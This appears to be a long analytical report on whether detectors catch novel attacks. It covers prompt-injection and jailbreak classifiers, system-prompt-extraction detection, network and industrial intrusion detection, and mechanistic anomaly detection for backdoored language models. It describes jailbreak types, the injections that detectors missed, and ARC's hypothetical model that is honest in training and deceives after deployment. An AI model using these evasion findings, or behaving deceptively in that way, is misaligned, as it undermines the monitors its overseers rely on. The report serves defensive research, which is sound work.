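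A rule can only use elements that the network has been trained to recognise. In the paper's test of deceptive marketing, a model slips self-promotion into medical advice, and the rule looks for building trust together with healthcare. Healthcare is not one of the 23 elements, so somebody has to collect examples, record the model's activations on them and train the network to recognise it. With healthcare added, GAVEL detected 73% of these conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4.

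Changing the monitored model also requires training a new network. The rules and example texts carry over, but activations differ between models, so the operator has to record them again. The researchers did this for four models. They also built a tool that uses language models to propose rules, identify missing elements and generate the examples. This saves labour, but the operator still has to train the network on each new element.

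In either case, somebody has to think of the misuse first. Until then, GAVEL can detect every element of a new scam without raising an alarm, because no rule combines them. If GAVEL has no element for the feature that distinguishes the misuse, no combination of its existing elements can single it out.

### Prompts from a new source

GPT-4.1 generated both the training examples for GAVEL's network and the conversations used to test it. A shared source like this can inflate a trained detector's test scores (see the previous section). *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the size of this effect for trained attack classifiers.

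Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain requests for harmful content and attempts to extract hidden information. The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a language model's activations into a probability of attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.996 in standard cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random so that every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest.

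That drop means the share of pairs in which the harmless prompt outscored the attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Part of the fall may come from pooling the scores, since a different classifier scored each held-out dataset and their scales may differ. Accuracy on single datasets, which pooling doesn't affect, also fell. In the six cases that Fomin could compare directly, the smallest drop was from 97.9% to 96.7% and the largest was from 94.5% to 69.1%.

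Results varied widely around the average. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in tool responses, when it used Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but none when it used those of the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. Both versions were trained on the same prompts. This is consistent with the first section's argument that a classifier's answers to unfamiliar prompts depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

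The gap probably arose because the classifier learned to recognise datasets. Fomin used 17 datasets for these tests, after merging one small dataset into another. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. The datasets were also easy to recognise, since a second classifier, trained to name a prompt's dataset from the same activations, was right 89% of the time.

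But Fomin does not conclude that such shortcuts cause the gap, for good reason. Five datasets that mixed attacks and harmless prompts still showed an average gap of 12.5 points. Fomin also identified 14 features that seemed to work only as dataset markers, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features took over. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points.

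### New source or new type?

A new dataset doesn't necessarily contain a new type of attack, so Fomin also held out whole categories. This table gives the share of prompts that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Held out from training | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect prompt injections | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset at a time | 71.1% | 70.8% | 62.3% | 94.2% |
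| The whole category | 44.6% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the whole category from the training data lowered performance by only about one point more than removing a single dataset, so most of the drop came from testing on a new source. The gap was larger for harmful requests because the two datasets in that category are very similar, and training on one partly prepared the classifier for the other.

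In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse, changing the type of attack while keeping the sources the same. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. Each time, they left one type of jailbreak out of the training data and tested the classifier on it.

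| Type of jailbreak held out | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The model should behave as a superior model | 100% |
| The model should enter "sudo mode", with unrestricted access | 100% |
| The model should play a character | 96% |
| The model should simulate a jailbroken model | 96% |
| The prompt gives moral reasons for breaking the rules | 92% |

When the classifier had seen every type in training, it detected 98%, so detection fell only slightly on new types. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because three of the five types (superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreak) belong to one family, and holding out one left two similar types in the training data. The moral appeals had no similar type there, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other type. Hawkins and colleagues also had type labels for only a few hundred prompts and labelled the rest with other classifiers,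 which were just over 80% accurate. Some jailbreaks of the held-out type may therefore have stayed in the training data under the wrong label.

Almost all the jailbreaks came from one collection, which also supplied the ordinary prompts, so their style and format stayed familiar even when the type was new. Fomin's classifier got about 71% right on jailbreaks from a new collection. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Fomin's results by category also suggest that a new source may reduce accuracy more than a new type does. An entirely new attack would differ in both, and a test that holds out only the type doesn't measure the effect of a new source.

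### Released detectors inside agents

Fomin trained classifiers for the experiment, whereas Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, audited fifteen prompt-injection detectors that developers had already released. The audit used two simulated environments for AI agents and an older benchmark. The environments were AgentDojo, where agents handle tasks such as e-mail, travel and banking, and τ-bench, where they work in customer service. The older benchmark, BIPIA, contains instructions hidden in e-mails, tables and code.

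Liu collected harmless tool outputs by replaying the tool calls supplied with the environments as correct solutions, without a language model or any attack. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and counted every output that changed as injected. Liu set the threshold for each detector on each benchmark so that 1% of harmless inputs raise an alarm. The table gives detection rates for five of the detectors.

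| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, and across all fifteen the rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold enough to remove those false alarms also removes almost all the detections.

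PIGuard's training data, which include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, explain much of this. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among those inputs, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document, so the 95.1% is a detection rate for variants of attacks PIGuard was trained on.

On τ-bench, Liu found that training on an attack's text didn't help PIGuard detect the attack in new surroundings. The 62 attacks planted there came from InjecAgent, and PIGuard had been trained on 53 of them, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. It detected 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs that contained one of the other nine.

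Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent environments without any known copies of the test attacks in its training data. Liu searched the five datasets of agent-style injections it had trained on and found no attack text from any of the benchmarks. Those datasets did contain instructions hidden in documents and tool responses, the same form that the attacks in both environments take. The search could find only exact copies, so the training data may have included paraphrases of the test attacks.

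Detectors can miss attacks even when their form is familiar. When Liu sorted the BIPIA attacks by goal, the hardest to detect were instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

Liu chose each threshold using the test data, which overstates the detectors' performance. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, fixed the thresholds in advance, as an operator has to. For ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, he set each threshold so that 1% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark of direct injections would raise an alarm, then left it unchanged for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

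The detectors also gave the attacks they missed an average estimated attack probability of about 1% or lower. All three passed, with high confidence, documents containing hidden instructions that made a model change the form of its output, for example by replying in a cipher or reversing the text. Sending inputs with middling scores to a person for review would therefore have caught few of the missed attacks.

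### A detector that kept its recall

AdvGuard, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is an exception to these failures. It detects attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. The researchers held out each of four families of attack in turn: one paraphrases its queries, one optimises them, one uses an AI agent trained to extract secrets, and one mutates existing prompts at random. AdvGuard detected 100% of the attacks in three families and 99.9% in the other, with no false alarms.

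AdvGuard runs a text classifier on each query, but it relies mainly on how a user's queries relate to one another. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, so a user who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity. A neural network trained on labelled clusters from attacks and harmless use then classifies each of these clusters as an attack or harmless. The network receives the strengths of the links and how they connect, but not the words of the queries.

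This makes the task easier than recognising a new jailbreak. All four families pursue the same goal by sending many similar queries. They differ mainly in how they produce the wording, which the network never receives, so for this detector a held-out family is closer to a variant than to a new type. Text classifiers have no such common trait to rely on, because a cipher instruction in an e-mail and a role-playing jailbreak share very little.

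The test conditions also helped AdvGuard. The harmless prompts in the training and test data came from the same collections, so AdvGuard did not face the change of source that hurt Fomin's classifiers. Each test had roughly 2,000 clusters, half of them attacks. With only about 1,000 harmless clusters, zero false positives is still compatible with a true rate of a few per thousand. In other tests, on long and varied conversations, AdvGuard's false-positive rate reached 3.4%.

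It is also unclear how much the trained network contributes to AdvGuard's ability to catch new attack families. AdvGuard sets its similarity threshold from 10,000 harmless queries and then looks for outliers, which is close to profile-based detection. When Nayan and colleagues tested the stages separately on three collections of conversations, the outlier search alone detected practically every attack. Adding the network mainly reduced false alarms, from 6.7% to 3.2% on one collection. The ability to catch new families may therefore come largely from the outlier search, which needs no examples of attacks.

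AdvGuard analyses a cluster only once it contains 30 queries. If an attacker gets the system prompt with a single well-chosen question, only the text classifier can catch the attack. On its own, that classifier detected at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests and 69% in another.

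## How well has profile-based detection caught new attacks on computers and networks?

A profile-based detector learns only from harmless activity, so every attack is new to it. It should therefore detect newly invented attacks about as well as long-known ones, whereas a signature-based detector should do much worse on the new ones. The 1999 DARPA evaluation let researchers check this by testing both kinds of detector on old and new attacks in the same simulated network.

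### Old and new attacks in the DARPA evaluation

*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test in which eight research groups received three weeks of simulated traffic and logs to build and tune their detectors. Two of the weeks contained no attacks, so that the groups could train profiles on them, and the other contained a few labelled attacks. The groups then ran their detectors on two more weeks of data without knowing where the attacks were. An alarm counted as a detection if it identified the right computer and a time during the attack or within a minute of it. When scoring each detector, the evaluators ignored attacks it was not designed to catch. They compared detectors at settings that caused at most ten false alarms a day.

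The best detector in each category of attack caught, on average, 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. No detector caught any instance of ten of the 58 attack types. Four of those ten were new, four were designed to be stealthy, and two were old.

The 19% mostly measures rule-based detection, because most of the best detectors relied on rules. They missed an attack through a flawed file-transfer program, ncftp, although it was visible in the recorded traffic, because nobody had written a rule for it. They missed slow scans because their rules had thresholds suited to fast ones. Other causes of misses would have affected profile-based detectors just as much. Some detectors did not monitor ARP, the protocol that links network addresses to physical machines, so their data contained no trace of an attack on ARP.

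Lippmann and colleagues single out one anomaly detector for good results. It used a neural network to analyse sequences of system calls on a Solaris computer, much as stide does with its stored sequences. It detected all 11 attacks in which an ordinary user gained administrator privileges, but so did two rule-based detectors. All 11 were plain or stealthy versions of attacks from the previous year's evaluation, so the rule writers had already seen the originals. It is impressive that the anomaly detector matched the rules without being given descriptions of the attacks, but this doesn't show whether it would have done better than rules on new types of attack.

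### Clues in the simulated traffic

Unrealistic background traffic is a bigger problem for testing profiles than for testing signatures, because a profile is learned entirely from that traffic. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, complains that the evaluators never showed that their simulated traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry many harmless oddities, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the evaluators had included them. The simulated traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days of training data from the 1998 evaluation, compared with about 500 for a university building with around 100 workstations. Lippmann and colleagues themselves warn that the low false-alarm rates may be due to the low volume and steady mix of traffic.

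Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much this mattered by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each packet sent to open a connection, records the values that occur during training, and then raises an alarm for any other value. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in two weeks. The top four detectors in the official evaluation caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

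Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server. The same detector now raised no alarms, true or false. The simulated training traffic had contained connections from only 29 outside addresses, so an unfamiliar address was a strong sign of an attack. The university server had received connections from 24,924 addresses. The training data was now so varied that the byte never took a new value in the test.

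Some of the original detections made no sense. For example, attacks on public web servers were caught because they came from unknown addresses, which is normal for visitors to such servers. Another of Mahoney and Chan's detectors had caught many attacks because a counter in the attack packets was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the evaluators had generated the two on different machines. When Mahoney and Chan tested five more serious anomaly detectors on the mixed traffic, the detectors caught fewer attacks than before, but for more plausible reasons.

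So a profile's high detection rate on the original DARPA data is weak evidence. The gap between 72% and 19% is probably more reliable, because most of the detectors behind it used rules describing attacks, and a detector that lacks a rule for an attack would miss it in real traffic too.

### Three assumptions

Profile-based detection may also rest on false assumptions, which better test data would not fix. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argue that researchers applied Denning's ideas about misuse of a single computer to networks with almost no changes. They question nine assumptions, including that attacks are rare, that attacks are abnormal, and that clean training data is available.

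Whether attacks are rare depends on whether scans count as attacks. On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Such heavy scanning is a serious problem for detectors that sort unlabelled traffic into clusters and treat the smallest as suspicious, because scans can form some of the largest clusters. It is less of a problem for a profile trained on traffic that contains no scans. Such a profile can flag scans however common they become, but most operators would not want millions of alarms about scans.

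The assumption that attacks are abnormal fails when an attacker does only what a legitimate user might do. In one DARPA attack, called "secret", a user with permission to read certain protected files sent them out of the network by ordinary means such as e-mail. Reading the files and sending e-mail were both normal for this user, and the act was an attack only because the site's policy prohibited moving those files. A rule can state that policy directly, and one rule-based detector caught all six attacks on protected files on the Solaris computer. More generally, an attacker who knows the profile may be able to stay within it. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of detectors that monitor individual computers, describe this as a known problem for profiles of system calls. They add that researchers have since demonstrated it for newer detectors too.

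Clean training data was easy to get in the DARPA evaluation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* includes two weeks without attacks, which the laboratory could guarantee because it had generated the traffic. The operator of a real network has to find and remove the attacks in recorded traffic. Gates and Taylor cite researchers who needed a great deal of screening just to remove scans and similar probes. Screening also removes only attacks that somebody can recognise, so it can leave in the training data the unfamiliar attacks that a profile is supposed to catch.

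In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested how much detection suffers when attacks are left in the training data. They used sensor data from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, and trained 11 detectors on normal readings plus attack readings equal to between 1% and 10% of the clean data. The harm depended heavily on the type of detector, and a detector's performance after training on clean data did not predict how much it would be harmed. Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data were among the worst affected. Principal component analysis, which summarises the training data by its main directions of variation, remained relatively stable.

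This pattern makes sense because a single attack in the training data can make similar readings look familiar to a nearest-neighbour detector, but it barely changes a summary of several hundred thousand readings. But the experiment probably overstates the harm to the detection of new attacks. For most of the detectors, the researchers did not separate the training and test readings by time, so the added readings could come from the same attacks as the test readings. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a detector can learn to accept an attack that is already under way. The attackers in the experiment also did not try to choose the most damaging readings, except in one variant, where they picked those closest to the normal average.

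### Learning what is new

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) try to explain why operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research on them. They argue that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. For example, an online shop can recommend products by looking for items similar to those a customer has bought. If it worked like an anomaly detector, it would look for items that people don't usually buy together, but there are vast numbers of such pairs and most of them mean nothing.

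A spam filter likewise learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. A profile-based detector has only examples of normal activity and must treat them as if they represented everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the paper's title. Sommer and Paxson conclude that machine learning is probably better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones, even though profiles are usually built to find new attacks.

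They also argue that an anomaly is not necessarily an attack. Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study of anomalies on a university computer science department's network. The causes were a broadcast storm (a runaway flood of messages), a faulty machine that kept transmitting, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. A detector would have been right to flag all four as unusual, but none was an attack.

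A profile cannot determine whether an anomaly is an attack, because what counts as an attack varies between sites. File sharing between users' computers may be forbidden at a military site but ordinary at a university. Someone has to investigate each anomaly and compare it with local policy, and Gates and Taylor doubt that busy administrators have the time. They suggest first deciding which malicious activities to detect, then working out which anomalies those activities would cause. This should reduce irrelevant alarms, but it makes the detector less able to catch attacks that nobody has thought of.

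The best reply to Sommer and Paxson is that a detector needn't learn what new attacks look like if it can learn normal activity well enough. Recognising familiar harmless connections is also finding more of what one has seen, and the detector can treat anything else as suspicious. This works only if normal activity is limited and stable, so the reply is much stronger for some systems than for others.

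### A profile for each server

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to network traffic in *IDSForge* by building a separate profile for each server. Traffic across a whole network varies enormously, but they argue that traffic to a single server is fairly stable because it depends on the services the server provides.

IDSForge trains a neural network on harmless flows, which are summaries of connections. For each flow, the network produces a range for every measured quantity that it considers relevant. A flow with 14 packets from the client and a mean packet length of 512 bytes might produce this description of normal traffic:

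9 ≤ packets from the client ≤ 22 and 430 ≤ mean packet length ≤ 610

Each description is a box in the space of possible flows, and a server's profile is the set of all its boxes. The detector raises an alarm over any flow that falls outside every box. IDSForge turns the boxes into rules for Suricata, a widely used network detector. These look like Snort rules, but they describe harmless traffic to let through instead of attacks to flag.

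Fu and colleagues tested IDSForge on six public datasets against two classifiers trained on labelled attacks and seven other anomaly detectors. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The table shows the scores for IDSForge, ContraMTD (the best of the other anomaly detectors) and Kitsune (an older detector that shares its name with one of the datasets).

| Dataset | IDSForge | ContraMTD | Kitsune |
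|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.65% | 94.14% | 54.99% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.89% | 94.82% | 82.42% |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 98.97% | 94.17% | 76.11% |
| TON-IoT | 99.48% | 93.42% | 79.48% |
| Kitsune dataset | 99.15% | 92.19% | 84.72% |
| CICIoT2023 | 98.79% | 92.88% | 78.36% |

None of these three detectors trained on attacks, so all of them could in principle catch new ones, but their results differ greatly. On a CIC-IDS2017 test set where half the flows were attacks, Kitsune labelled 57% of flows correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fu and colleagues attribute the low score to Kitsune's use of a single threshold for all kinds of harmless traffic.

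The most relevant experiment for new attacks used CIC-IDS2017, which covers Monday to Friday, with no attacks on Monday. IDSForge, trained only on Monday's traffic, reached an F1 score of 97.55% on a test set with attacks from the whole week. The two attack classifiers, trained on labelled data up to Tuesday, reached only 78.57% and 63.29%, but caught up after training on the full week. This is what one would expect if they had known only the kinds of attack that occurred by Tuesday. The result also answers part of Sommer and Paxson's objection, because a profile of normal traffic did better on attacks from later days than models trained on attacks.

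Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. With the full training data, IDSForge detected 99.64% of attacks in CIC-IDS2017 at a false-positive rate of 0.34%. At that rate, the dataset's roughly 2.27 million harmless flows, from a network with 25 users, would produce around 1,500 false alarms a day. The DARPA evaluation allowed ten a day, and Lippmann and colleagues considered more than hundreds a day too expensive. An operator could probably group many of the alarms, but a high F1 score on a test set that is half attacks is still a poor guide to precision on a real network, where attacks are usually a much smaller share of the traffic (Axelsson's base-rate argument).

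Knowledge of attacks may also have influenced the design. Fu and colleagues chose box-shaped boundaries after comparing six kinds of boundary on CIC-IDS2017, one of the datasets they later used for testing. This concern applies less to the other five datasets, but all six are public, and several come from test networks. A check like Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector would show how many of the attacks are easy to spot for accidental reasons. Fu and colleagues leave for future work tests on large-scale production traffic and against attackers who imitate the profile.

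Detectors probably score lower in practice. Heinzl and Nissl cite work showing that benchmark results overstate how well detectors that monitor individual computers perform under more realistic conditions. Of the 38 recent papers they examined on such detectors, 28 either trusted the recorded evidence or left tampering with it out of scope. If an intruder deletes the log entries that would have looked abnormal, the detector can't flag them, even if its profile of normal behavior is perfect.

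IDSForge does less to distinguish attacks from harmless anomalies. Each alarm comes with the nearest box and the conditions that the flow broke, such as a maximum packet length, which gives an analyst somewhere to start. But a new website feature could also lengthen packets and break the same condition.

### Industrial plants

Profiles should work even better in a factory or water-treatment plant than on a server, because the machines repeat the same physical process and their controllers exchange messages at regular intervals. Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University ran into three difficulties when they tried to build a single profile covering both the network and the physical process of an industrial control system (ICS) in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026).

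The method needed categories instead of continuous measurements, so the researchers had to choose boundaries between, for example, "low" and "medium" tank levels. The best way to set these boundaries depended on the measure of success. Quantiles, which put equal numbers of readings into each category, gave an accuracy of 77% and a precision of 71%, but a detection rate that rounds to zero. Accuracy was high only because most of the data were harmless. Two other methods detected about 15% of the attacks. One likely reason for such misses is that a quite abnormal reading can still fall into an ordinary category, which removes the anomaly from the detector's input.

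The group also tried a detector based on a large language model, hoping to avoid setting parameters by hand. Monitoring the whole SWaT plant required more memory than the 96 gigabytes their computer had. When they monitored parts of the plant separately, the detector raised alarms almost constantly, except in one part where the readings varied little.

The third difficulty was that normal behaviour can change even when the machines do not. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant and changed only how its devices communicated. The table shows the time between packets on two of the links, with the standard deviation in brackets.

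| Connection | First link | Third link |
|---|---|---|
| Wired | 46.06 ms (0.37) | 100.00 ms (0.02) |
| Wireless, good conditions | 46.06 ms (0.37) | 100 ms (0.12) |
| Wireless, heavy disturbance | 45.97 ms (1.47) | 100 ms (0.67) |

The averages hardly changed, but the spread grew. Suppose an operator builds a profile on the wired network and sets an alarm at four standard deviations, as in the first section's example. If the intervals on the disturbed channel follow a bell curve, about 31% of those on the first link and 90% of those on the third would raise an alarm. Chebyshev's limit of 6.25% no longer applies, because normal behaviour has changed since training. Lenz and colleagues did not count alarms, but they warn that a detector based on timing cannot distinguish a disturbed channel from an attack.

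The problem with the language model, and much of the problem with wireless links, is false alarms, although Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* presents these findings as blind spots. Building the profile on the disturbed channel would remove most of the timing alarms but could create a real blind spot. The same four-standard-deviation rule would then accept any interval within about 6 milliseconds of the average on the first link, compared with 1.5 on the wired network. An attack that shifted the timing by 3 milliseconds would usually raise no alarm.

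## Can a profile of a model's internal activity reveal behaviour nobody has described?

A backdoored image classifier may label a photograph "aeroplane" because the photograph shows an aeroplane or because it contains the attacker's trigger. The label is the same either way, so a detector that monitors only outputs can't tell the two cases apart. The model's activations may still differ, and whoever runs the model can record them.

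Mechanistic anomaly detection applies profile-based detection to a model's internal activity. The operator collects inputs on which they trust the model to work normally and builds a profile of how the model processes them. The detector then flags later outputs that seem to come from a different internal process, even if the outputs look ordinary. GAVEL also uses activations, but it matches them against rules written for a known kind of misuse.

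### The usual output for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano posed the problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. Normally the model predicts pictures of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. If a robber is about to swap the diamond for a good fake, the model may predict exactly the same pictures for a different reason, and someone who checks only those pictures will not notice the difference.

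Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, but this method looks for inputs, strange or not, that the model handles in an unusual way. Let f(x) be a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted inputs.

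If this worked, it might catch the third grade of novelty from the first section, behaviour that nobody had thought to list. Christiano considers a model that gives honest answers in training because it calculates that this will help it survive, then gives deliberately wrong ones after deployment. Nobody would have to predict the subject of the wrong answers. But the model already makes this calculation about survival on the trusted inputs, so the calculation is part of the profile. The detector would have to respond to the switch from honest answers to strategic ones, but Christiano expects both to use the same parts of the model.

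ARC planned to find a formal explanation of the normal behaviour and then check whether that explanation also covered the new case, but at the time ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation. The detectors below use simpler statistics, and researchers have tested them mostly on backdoors. ARC recommended backdoors as a first test because they are easy to create and leave no doubt about which outputs are anomalous, but acknowledged that they are much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a tampered camera.

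### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest method records the activations at one layer of the model for each trusted input. It then calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The score of a new input with activations x is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance of a single activation is the number of standard deviations it lies from the mean, as in Denning's 1987 profiles. When there are several activations, the distance also accounts for the correlations between them.

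Suppose a layer has only two activations. Over the trusted inputs their means are 3 and 5, each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a and b are a new input's deviations from the two means, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

An input with activations (5, 7) has a = 2 and b = 2, so D² is 1.6/0.36 and D is about 2.1. An input with activations (5, 3) has a = 2 and b = −2, so D² is 14.4/0.36 and D is about 6.3. Each activation in both inputs is two standard deviations from its mean, so a detector that checked activations one at a time would treat the two inputs alike. A Mahalanobis detector with a threshold of 4 flags only the second input, because one of its activations is above its mean and the other is below.

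The same example shows how the method can fail. If an abnormal process produced the activations (4, 6), the distance would be about 1.1, which is not unusual, so the method would miss it. A harmless question on an unfamiliar subject could produce (5, 3) and cause a false alarm. The profile describes where activations usually lie, which is only a rough substitute for the reasons ARC wanted to compare.

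Real layers have thousands of activations, often more than there are trusted examples. In that case the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, and researchers have to adjust it slightly or work with fewer dimensions. Each layer also produces its own score, so they have to choose one or combine them.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" language models. It fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but to follow a faulty rule when the prompt names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 is 36. Alice's answers count as normal and Bob's as anomalous, but the two are often the same. For example, the model should answer "false" for both names when asked whether 12 + 14 = 50, so the output doesn't show which rule it used.

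In their first experiments, published in December 2023, the researchers built a profile from easy questions put to Alice and tested it on hard questions put to both. The average AUROC was 0.95. In a later post, EleutherAI pointed out that this task was too easy, because a detector could score perfectly just by recognising the name in the prompt. A realistic trigger would probably be much subtler.

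The researchers therefore made a harder version with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They built the profile from the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested it on the hardest quarter, using 12 other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, a small language model, the Mahalanobis distance had the best average of the detectors trained only on trusted examples, at 0.87.

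Another detector reached 0.94, but its builders had also given it the test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's. Such a detector has an advantage when the same anomaly occurs many times, because the anomalous examples resemble one another. Its score is not evidence about novel threats as defined in the first section, since the data used to build it included Bob's behaviour. An operator who wants to catch something the first time it happens needs the first kind of detector.

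*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compares Mistral with a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors using the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral, slightly less than in the earlier post, and 0.74 on Llama. These averages hide most of the detail, so the table gives the best AUROC of any detector built from trusted examples alone.

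| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 0.583 (rule not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.957 | 0.558 (rule not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 (rule not learned) |

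On the last three tasks, Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect and the low scores mean little. The population task is more informative because Llama did learn Bob's rule, but the best detector scored only 0.58 there, compared with 0.99 on Mistral. Even these scores overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because an operator would have to choose one before seeing any anomalies. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks, and warn that performance in a real application could fall to chance.

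The science questions were a poor test for Mistral too. More than 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while more than 99% in the test set were "false". The profile was therefore built almost entirely on one answer and tested on the other, whichever speaker the prompt named. The researchers hadn't intended this, but normal behaviour can change similarly in real use.

One result does support the idea behind the method. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer and 0.79 where they differed, so the detector wasn't simply responding to wrong answers. It may have been responding to the faulty rule, or to some internal trace of which kind of speaker the prompt named.

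Johnston and colleagues also tried guessing what the anomaly would look like. They trained a classifier on activations to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would recognise Bob's errors. On Mistral it averaged 0.64, well below the profiles. This is a small point in favour of profiles, which did better without any description of the unknown behaviour than the classifier did with a plausible one.

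### How far apart the clusters are

If Alice's questions and Bob's questions produce two clusters of activations, a profile of Alice's cluster should work when the other one is far away. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI measured this at each layer by dividing the squared distance between the two centres by the total variance of the activations:

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups together, and its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the activations. When S is 0.01, the distance between the groups' centres is a tenth of the typical spread, and when S is 0.1, it is about a third.

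Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. AUROC rose steeply between the two values. The clusters were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, which explains much of the difference between the models. Llama also applied Bob's rules less strongly outside arithmetic, but this explains only part of the difference. In the sentiment task, models applied Bob's rule strongly and the detectors still did poorly.

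Two more elaborate profiles had the same limit. One used a local outlier factor, which compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. The other used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It counted how many of an input's active features had never been active on trusted inputs. Across tasks and layers, the scores of these two detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so an operator would gain little by running all three.

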